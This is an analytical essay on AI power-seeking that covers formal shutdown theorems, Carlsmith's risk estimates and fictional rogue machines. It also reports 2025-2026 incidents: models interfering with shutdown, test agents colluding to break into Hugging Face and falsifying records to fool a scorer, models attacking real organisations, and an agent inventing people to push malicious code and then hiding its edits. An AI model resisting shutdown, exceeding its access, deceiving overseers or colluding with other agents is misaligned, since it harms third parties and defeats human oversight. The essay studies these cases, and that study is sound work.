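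Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on what happens on the way. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while a working agent can usually end up in many others. They illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. If the player dies, the game stays on one final screen, but a living player can reach thousands of other arrangements. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

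The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The agent behaves optimally, which even superhuman systems rarely do in complicated environments.
- The possibilities after one action really do contain a copy of those after the other. Irregular randomness in the environment can spoil the match.
- "Most" reward functions means most ways of redistributing the same rewards, with each way counting equally.

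Turner and colleagues discussed all of these limits. They expected their main conclusions to hold more widely, and conjectured but didn't prove that agents which care a lot about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

### Does a wish to dominate have to evolve?

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected this idea in a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because humans happen to have both. In their view, humans evolved this wish while competing with each other for survival and status, and a machine without that history wouldn't have it unless somebody built it in.

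This is a good argument against revolt stories, but Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook that records Minsky's example, replied that it doesn't address the instrumental argument, because a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In an online exchange with LeCun that year, he described a machine whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the machine has a button that would disable that person. If pressing the button carries no penalty, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing it, even if the machine has no survival instinct and no dislike of the person.

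LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. The example with four outcomes shows how a safeguard could work. Suppose that the agent loses an amount $c$ for resisting shutdown. Staying on is then best with probability

$$P = \frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}$$

With no penalty, this gives three cases out of four. With a penalty of 0.25, it gives about half, and with a penalty of 1, which is the whole distance between the worst and best possible outcomes, it gives none.

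LeCun is therefore right that the tendency can be designed away in principle, and Omohundro's definition of a drive already allows for that. Russell and LeCun disagree about how hard it would be. A penalty for resisting shutdown works only if it covers every way of resisting, including ones the engineers haven't thought of, and only if training gives the machine the penalty they intended. Russell prefers to make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it treats an attempt to switch it off as information about that. If it thinks its owner knows more about this than it does, it has a reason to allow the shutdown.

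### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but doesn't think this is enough to predict a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it.
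- They would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals can find something useful and still decide it isn't worth the harm. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity, but that its defenders have mostly supported the claim that power would be useful to those systems.

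He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues. First, they show at most that an agent would avoid shutdown, which is far from showing that it would take over the world. Second, avoiding shutdown matters mainly if the agent is already doing something terrible and people want to stop it. Third, their technical meaning of "power" is broader than the ordinary one. An agent whose goal is to save the whales gains power in their sense whenever it gets into a better position to save whales, and this may not harm humanity at all. Turner and colleagues had largely conceded the gap between their result and human disempowerment, since they left that link as a conjecture.

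Thorstad's second objection is that the result depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep. In the example with four outcomes, replacing $O$ with nine dream states would make Dreamland best in nine cases out of twelve. If the counting argument is sound, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless, but if a clever agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict what it would do.

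This is a serious problem for the counting argument, but it doesn't affect Russell's. A machine that wants coffee delivered would place the same low value on every state in Dreamland, because none of them contains a delivery. Russell's reasoning starts from the machine's goal, so the number of ways to be switched off doesn't matter.

Finally, Thorstad objects that a particular agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If his options also included blackmail, murder and a hundred other crimes, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but he would be no more likely to commit a crime. His upbringing made some values much more probable than others, and he expects training to do the same for an intelligent machine.

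Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this too, writing that developers try to choose good reward functions but that it may be hard to choose one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question about its behaviour may differ from what it does. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he notes that no known case of goal misgeneralisation has produced anything close to the kind of goal that would lead a system to disempower humanity.

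Thorstad also draws on another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who found that superintelligent agents may have some tendency to keep their options open. Gallow doubts that this would make them disempower people. Doing so might close off options, since there would be fewer other agents to deal with. And an agent with this tendency need not do everything possible to protect its options. Gallow thinks nobody can show that AI agents would seek power in a worrying sense without assuming much more about what they want.

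### From ideal agents to trained ones

An optimal policy is a mathematical ideal, and no company trains one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents, then extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the main extensions. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a similar result for any decision-making method that people can direct at different goals, whether or not it is optimal. The result concerns tendencies across many possible goals and doesn't establish what any one agent will do. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that an agent that has learned one of the many goals that fit its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

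Krakovna and Kramar's argument fits well with the concern about goal misgeneralisation. If many goals are consistent with an agent's training, as two were in CoinRun, and most of them give it a reason to stay on, it will probably learn one that does. But this again assumes these goals are roughly equally likely, and training may make some much more likely than others.

Turner himself came to doubt that we can learn much about trained systems from the theorems. He has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. During reinforcement learning, the reward determines how the training program adjusts the system, but the resulting system need not represent the reward or try to get more of it. Similarly, a dog trained with biscuits may go on sitting when told to after the biscuits stop. If he is right, a theorem about which policies maximise most reward functions is of little use for predicting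 the behaviour of a system that doesn't maximise one. Some trained systems do come to pursue something like reward, as the models that reason about their graders show, so his point is better understood as a warning against assuming that a system will.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the thesis that withstands such criticism. He notes that the earlier theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a sum of rewards over time, and make substantial assumptions about the agent's situation. His model is a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent can value those outcomes in any way, and an observer who knows nothing about its goals treats every way of distributing the same values among the outcomes as equally likely. He still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls a substantive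 assumption.

Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth, but may not predict much. Without knowing what an agent wants, we often can't tell which of two options gives it more power. For example, control of a shipping company and control of a television station are useful for different things. The claim becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its goal, an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as it could from any other position.

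The thesis may therefore be a poor guide to an AI's everyday behaviour but a better guide to what it would do if it could take over. That would make it harder to learn about the danger by watching weaker systems. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe, and says it is unclear whether removing an unwanted tendency from an AI will be difficult.

### Do current models resist shutdown?

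Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, tested the claim about shutdown in 2025. It gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

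Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the models might have been confused by their instructions, which told them both to complete the problems and to accept the shutdown without making clear which mattered more. When the two researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, the models they tested stopped resisting. This explanation is less alarming than a survival instinct, but it still means the models treated shutdown as an obstacle to their work when their instructions were unclear.

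Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models. Resistance generally fell, but a few models, including o3 and xAI's Grok 4, still interfered in some runs. Models were also more likely to resist when told they would never run again. Confusion about priorities doesn't easily explain that difference, because the maths problems were the same. The models may have been imitating how people or fictional machines react when told this. The same may also be true of Anthropic's experiment in which models used blackmail.

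In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still called it an open question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. Counting how often a model resists shutdown can't settle this, since the model might have misread an instruction, been trying to finish its task, or valued staying on.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides evidence about gathering resources rather than avoiding shutdown. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the attack, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI's agents had worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that it might be generally useful to the group. Earlier reward hacks had mostly served a particular plan for cheating. Gathering something because it will probably be useful is much closer to what Omohundro predicted of his chess robot. Some of the agents also gave up their own working environments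 to pass information to others. A simple instinct for self-preservation does not easily explain this, but it fits Bostrom's remark that software which can copy itself may put its goal ahead of the survival of any one copy.

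## Which steps of the technical argument do the stories keep, change or leave out?

Even if most goals would give an AI a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, a catastrophe would not follow from that alone. The complete argument has five premises:

1. An AI system pursues a goal that its developers did not intend.
2. It pursues that goal over a long period and never counts the job as done.
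3. It can gain power over people, and having power would help it reach the goal.
4. People don't notice the problem in time, or can't correct it.
5. The result is catastrophic for humanity as a whole.

### Carlsmith's estimates

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to put numbers on an argument of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper considers what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. Such a system would outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It would also make plans using a model of the world that accurately represents what gaining power over people would achieve.

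Each of his estimates assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's estimate | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
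| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith chose these numbers before ChatGPT existed, and in May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent. Even in 2021 he didn't trust them much. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He also worried that splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the result, because people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain. A version with only three premises also gave him about 5 per cent, though by then he was used to thinking in six. A catastrophe could also happen in ways his premises don't cover.

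Carlsmith gave his lowest estimates to the premises that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and that damage would grow into a total loss of human power. A trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far short of humanity losing control of its future. He expected smaller failures to come first and to prompt recalls, new laws or even international bans, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power. He also thought these responses might not be enough if AI improved very quickly, or if careful developers kept losing out to careless ones.

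Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on the idea of a maximiser, although a goal with no stopping point would make the argument stronger. He sees short-term goals as a promising safeguard, because an AI that has little time to use power has less to gain from it. But he expects people to want AI for long-term work such as running companies, and a very capable system might do a lot of harm even in an afternoon.

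Having the wrong goal is also different from seeking power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises in simpler terms, treats the two as separate claims. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that manages an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its goal makes it cut one of them off during certain storms. This could be very harmful, but it doesn't threaten humanity unless the AI also does something like hacking into other computers or stopping people from removing it from the job. He compares ordinary accidents to a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

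### Four stories against the five premises

| Premise | The apprentice's broom | Skynet | HAL | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended goal | Shown: nobody says how much water is enough | Assumed: the film barely explains why it turns on everyone | Shown in the novel, unclear in the film | Assumed: somebody makes a mistake before the story starts |
| No stopping point | Shown | Contradicted: its war would end with the last human | Contradicted: the mission has an end | Shown |
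| Gaining power | Contradicted: the broom only fetches water | Assumed: the military gives it the missiles | Partly shown: he already runs the ship, but kills people who could stop him | Motive shown, ability assumed |
| Failed correction | Shown until the master comes home | Shown at first, contradicted when people win the war | Contradicted: Bowman disconnects him | Assumed |
| Catastrophe for humanity | Contradicted: a flooded house | Shown, but not as permanent | Contradicted: four deaths | Shown |

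The broom has the same kind of fault as Carlsmith's electrical grid. It does damage because its goal is badly specified, but it never tries to get a bigger jar or avoid the hatchet, and it is the apprentice who creates the second broom. "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" therefore illustrates a wrong goal with no stopping point well, but is a poor illustration of everything that is supposed to make an AI more dangerous than other faulty equipment.

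Skynet has enormous power from the start, so *The Terminator* can't show how a machine might acquire it. The series comes closest to the technical argument in *Terminator 2* (1991), when Skynet's frightened operators try to shut it down and it responds by starting a nuclear war. An AI with almost any goal would have some reason to resist being shut down. But the people in the films eventually defeat Skynet, which is why it sends a robot back in time, whereas in Carlsmith's argument humanity loses power permanently.

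HAL is a better example of an AI resisting correction. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include misleading people and resisting attempts to monitor an AI or shut it off, and HAL conceals what he knows and kills most of the people who could disconnect him. He doesn't do the other things on Carlsmith's list that would have made him much harder to stop, such as copying himself to another computer, and Bowman gets back into the ship and disconnects him by hand.

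Only the paperclip maximiser covers all five premises, and it does so by assuming the difficult ones. Bostrom specifies the goal and makes the AI superintelligent, so he doesn't have to explain how an AI that manages a factory comes to control a planet or why nobody intervenes. He does explain why the AI would seek more resources. Carlsmith cites a small experiment that makes this explanation more believable. OpenAI trained two teams of simple AIs to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. Both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, because these were useful for winning. OpenAI may have designed the experiment to encourage this behaviour, and nobody in it was trying to prevent it, so it is only weak evidence about systems whose developers are trying to prevent such behaviour.

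The stories also contain features that the argument could do without.

| Feature | The apprentice's broom | Skynet | HAL in the film | Paperclip maximiser | Does the argument depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | No | Yes, or at least fear | Unclear | No | No |
| Consciousness | No sign of it | Yes | Apparently | Doesn't matter | No |
| Taking an order too literally | Yes | No | No | Only in the factory version | No |
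| Unlimited goal | Yes | No | No | Yes | No, but it helps |
| Number of systems | One, then two | One, with an army of robots | One | One | It could be one or many |
| Who could have stopped it? | The master | Its operators, if they had acted sooner | Bowman | Its programmers, before they switched it on | Nobody succeeds in time |

In films, a machine often turns hostile because it has become "self-aware". The awareness in the technical argument is more practical. *A Review of the Evidence* describes AI systems that know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are still in training. This knowledge would help them behave well until they had more freedom. Neither this knowledge nor Carlsmith's strategic awareness requires an AI to feel anything.

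A single machine to blame suits both a story and an older version of the argument. Swoboda and colleagues include a step in which an AI repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence, after which nobody can outwit it. Carlsmith relies less on this step. In his version, many systems could each take a little power, which could add up to more than people can recover.

All four stories barely cover why organisations would use a dangerous system. Goethe's apprentice is showing off while his master is out. Carlsmith is more concerned about companies that know the risk and use the system anyway, because it is profitable or because a competitor might deploy one first. Such a decision would be harder to dramatise than a flood, but it may matter more than how an order is worded.

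### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

Hibbard objected in 2006 that a machine able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a face. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, extends the objection to all such scenarios, including the paperclips and an AI that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls them "self-refuting" because they assume that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to hand it the universe without testing it, and that an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains would misunderstand a simple request. Pinker thinks weighing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't forget to include it when building an intelligent machine.

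Loosemore (2014) makes a more detailed case in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, named after an imaginary AI that is supposed to make people happy and decides to put them all on drips. If its programmers tell it that its reasoning can go wrong and that this plan is an example, the story works only if the AI answers that it doesn't care. But the AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a calculation short. The story assumes that it would trust its conclusions anyway. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and he thinks no coherent system could function with such a contradiction.

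He blamed the assumption on a design in which an AI uses explicit logic to pursue a goal stated in one place. He preferred systems more like the brain, where many weak constraints jointly determine what the system does and no single badly worded goal decides everything. He predicted that even a logical AI would notice the flaw in its design and rebuild itself to be more like the brain.

A commenter in the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replied that an AI can doubt its beliefs without doubting its goal. Suppose the nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a set of training examples. If the programmers say they meant something else, the nanny learns a new fact about them, but the drips still produce chemistry that matches the examples. Knowing that it makes mistakes gives the nanny a reason to recheck the chemistry but no reason to want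 a different goal, and it would have an instrumental reason to protect the one it has. This also casts doubt on Loosemore's prediction that the AI would repair itself.

Loosemore's supporters answered that engineers have no reason to keep an AI's goals separate from what it learns. That is sensible advice, but someone still has to build a system that follows it. Language models are neural networks, so they are closer to the designs Loosemore favoured than to the ones he criticised, but some of them still cheat on their tasks.

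Loosemore does find a weak point in one of Yudkowsky's examples. Yudkowsky liked the idea of having an AI check its plans with its programmers, but warned that the AI might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to ask first would start rewiring before it had asked. The answer depends on what the AI values. An AI with a firm rule to ask before acting would break that rule if it rewired anyone without asking, but one that wants as much approval as possible wouldn't be breaking any rule, because rewired programmers approve of everything.

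The general reply to Pinker and Loosemore is that understanding a wish is different from being motivated to fulfil it. People know that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, and they still use contraception without thinking they have misunderstood anything. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to lose at chess, which wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent. He expects capable AI to understand what people want, since much of its work will require it. He thinks the difficulty is getting it to pursue those things for their own sake.

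This answers Pinker's point about a foolish machine. His point about foolish people is harder to dismiss, because it concerns whether anyone would notice and correct the problem. Carlsmith largely agrees that ordinary testing would reveal many dangerous systems before anyone used them. This is one reason he put the chance that safe systems would be much harder to build at no more than 40 per cent. He worries that an AI with long-term goals might behave well during tests to pass them, and that some developers would take the risk anyway. Pinker also argues that an AI without human help would be a brain in a vat. People have since provided such help by giving AI agents internet access and letting them run their own code.

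### Have language models settled the matter?

"The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an essay by Yudkowsky, describes a genie that does something very like throwing an elderly mother through the window of a burning house, because the wish was only for her to be further from the building. A chatbot asked how to get an elderly relative out of a burning house won't suggest that. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought that people at MIRI should therefore regard the problem of specifying human values as easier than they used to.

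Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had once expected it to be hard to get a machine to give usable judgements about which outcomes are good or bad, quite apart from making it act on them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would give such judgements to anyone who asked, and they were about as sensible as an average person's. Many readers thought he was claiming more than this, but he didn't say that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also accepted that MIRI had always expected a powerful AI to understand those values, though an AI could understand them and still lie about them or say nothing.

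Barnett's evidence included a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares, who showed Mickey Mouse's broom from *Fantasia* and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Soares said the flood happened because Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett predicted that near-future AI systems would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, and offered to bet on their ability to tell good outcomes from bad.

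Soares has said that most of the problem lies in getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all, and much less of it in choosing the goal. He recalled that people had always expected an AI to be able to read Wikipedia and work out what humans value. But his colleague Rob Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected machines to become so good with language so early. MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports parts of both accounts. It calls writing out an operator's full intentions "implausible if not impossible", even for simple tasks, but warns that an AI that could work out those intentions might not pursue them.

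Other critics replied that judgement as good as an average person's would not be enough. A far more capable AI could search for outcomes that the judge rates highly only by mistake, as happened on a small scale when Gao and his colleagues optimised language models against a reward model. Barnett had anticipated this reply and thought it unfairly raised the standard, because Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements an ordinary person would make. He has a good case about what the essay says. But over-optimisation is a problem regardless of what MIRI wrote, because a judge that is reliable about everyday outcomes can still be unreliable about the strange ones a powerful optimiser would find.

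A year later, Barnett put his main point more simply, writing that people who worried about AI around 2015 often imagined it would carry out a goal rigidly, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This is true of most ordinary requests, but the model that usually went on reward hacking after METR told it not to can hardly have misunderstood the instruction. Reviewers later disagreed about why the discussion of Barnett's post had gone badly. One blamed his confrontational tone. Another wrote that people in the field had changed their minds between about 2007 and 2023, and that defensive critics had attacked him for claims he never made.

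A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, proposes aiming for an AI that follows instructions safely instead of complete agreement about values. Most importantly, the AI must reject any opportunity to go rogue. Its other motives could then be somewhat strange without causing a disaster. Bostrom's hypothetical superintelligence would instead be safe because it wants nothing more than to serve humanity. Developers of the instruction-following AI would still need to know that it would keep refusing to go rogue when it was more capable and had better opportunities.

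Language models have therefore weakened the sorcerer's apprentice story more than the rest of the argument. A developer in 2026 has little reason to fear that a chatbot will continue a task until it causes harm because nobody told it when to stop. The squiggle version of the paperclip maximiser, in which training produces a goal that nobody asked for, doesn't depend on a misunderstanding and remains possible.

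### What a story can do for an argument

One coherent story in which an intelligent machine covers the Earth in paperclip factories is enough to cast doubt on the claim that such a machine could never do something so senseless. Bostrom used the paperclip example this way in 2003, to argue against the idea that a superintelligence must have human motives.

Showing that such an outcome is likely takes much more. A sceptical Scientific American article about the paperclip maximiser objects that doomsday scenarios need a long series of if-then steps. Carlsmith partly shared this concern, and described his own argument as "a very specific way things could go". A commenter on Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* answered that the scenarios are only illustrations, and that there are too many ways to fail for anyone to guard against each one. If so, finding a flaw in the dopamine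 drip story does little to show that AI is safe. But the claim that there are many ways to fail needs its own evidence, which inventing more stories doesn't provide.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied where people who discuss AI risk differ. They used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had two people check the results for 30 speakers. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that 82 per cent contradicted each other. The speakers mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

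These are guests on a single podcast, and they may not have given their full reasoning there. Still, stories help little with either question, because the writer chooses the outcome. Goethe has the sorcerer come home, so the apprentice recovers from his failure, whereas nobody recovers from the paperclip maximiser because Bostrom gave it no equal.

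## Do the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 resemble the stories?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a language model that can use software tools and work through many steps without supervision.) Nobody had asked these agents to attack a real company. Similar incidents became public over the following weeks, and journalists explained them by referring to King Midas, genies and rogue machines.

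### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gave an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent had to use to obtain a "flag", a string of text that proved it had succeeded. Agents were told that a flag obtained any other way would not count. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898.

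*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from what they published.

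OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from each other and from the open internet. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave a message for the others and asked for help. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and any of them could have passed by handing it in. But they had also read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how each of them had got its flag. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to fool it.

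The attack grew out of this effort. Some agents targeted private data held by Hugging Face because it might reveal how the scorer worked. They got into the company's systems on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private collections of code.

Early the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended their runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, ending the attack. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to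 its own models.

OpenAI said the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that most seemed to care more about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30. These figures are rough because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the agents' reasoning and didn't have time to check its work carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

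The agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task. One acknowledged this, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed some restraint. One refused to take part. Another could have deleted or restarted machines at Hugging Face and decided not to, though it went on exploring them. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it thought this would be manipulative. No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it.

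### Other tests, and a Pilates class

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems while trying to capture a flag. A misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

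According to CyberScoop, the three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also noticed, but then took the 2026 date on the computer's clock as proof that it was in a simulation. The newest model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after trying and failing to abort.

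The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with its own tests in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its staff stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

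These were all tests of hacking ability. In a lower-stakes Australian case, Anadolu reports that a man asked an AI agent to get him into a popular Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. This is a press report, without a technical investigation like the one that followed the attack on Hugging Face. If it is accurate, an everyday request can lead to the same kind of behaviour outside a hacking test.

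In an earlier case involving resources, researchers working with ROME, an agent built at Alibaba, noted in December 2025 that it had made unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency, according to the Hindustan Times. The newspaper also describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, in which an agent that had lost its working memory wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure. The scripts had no obvious connection with any task, so this case is hard to explain as a machine pursuing a narrow goal too well.

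### How well does the narrow-goal story fit?

| Incident | Limited task | Means the agents sought | Problem with the set-up | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Obtain a flag in a set way | Access to another company's data | Tasks that no model could solve | Many runs stopped unexpectedly, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Capture a flag | Access to three organisations' systems | An internet connection left open by mistake | One model stopped by itself, and Anthropic found all three incidents in a later review |
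| AISI's tests | Solve a cybersecurity challenge | Accounts, malicious code and other people's approval | Some prompts wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution | AISI stopped the tests |
| The Pilates class | Book a place | Access to the booking system | None reported | The man moved up the waiting list |

In each case somebody set a limited task, and the agent sought access to other people's systems because that would help it do the task. There is little sign of malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune (2026) reports his impression that it was somewhat cautious. The agents did deceive, but mostly to get past an obstacle. At OpenAI they falsified some records of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wrote that they did this to trick the automated scorer.

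The agents in these incidents had much more limited goals than the paperclip maximiser. Those at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score with a fixed amount of computing. One planned an experiment on the scorer, but cancelled it because it estimated that its flag was already more than 90 per cent likely to be right and the experiment might spoil its result. A maximiser that pursues every fraction of a per cent wouldn't have accepted that level of certainty.

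Even so, the attack resembles Bostrom's scenario in which an AI asked for exactly a million paperclips might never stop checking its count. The agents had their flags within hours, and they broke into another company largely because they weren't sure the flags would be accepted. A goal that a system can finish is less of a safeguard if the system will go to great lengths to make sure it has finished.

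The old advice to word a wish carefully might have helped AISI, which hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off parts of the internet. It had thought models with safety training wouldn't need such instructions. OpenAI's agents, however, had a clear instruction about which route to use and spent days looking for ways around it.

The stories also contain nothing like the cooperation between OpenAI's agents. When Goethe's apprentice splits his broom in two, the two brooms fetch twice as much water, but they don't organise themselves. The agents set up mailboxes, appointed coordinators and gave each other the right to veto plans. Some gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest, which an agent pursuing only its own score would have had no reason to do. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, and thinks this training led them to cooperate in a situation where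 it didn't want them to.

The closest comparison to Mythos 5's mistake about the date is *WarGames*, in which a computer's game nearly starts a real war. AISI is also unsure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation hasn't knowingly decided to hurt anyone, but it can still hurt real people.

### Midas, genies and "rogue" AI

Several writers drew on old stories. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, compares the agents to genies in *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier on Security). He retells the story of Midas and writes that in three of the cases the AI completed its task in ways its controllers had not intended. In Romania, Jucan's *O problemă tehnologică teoretizată cu decenii în urmă a devenit realitate* (2026) begins with Midas and then discusses Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*. The Foundation for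 American Innovation's policy essay *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* claims that Goethe's poem "captures the current state of AI alignment".

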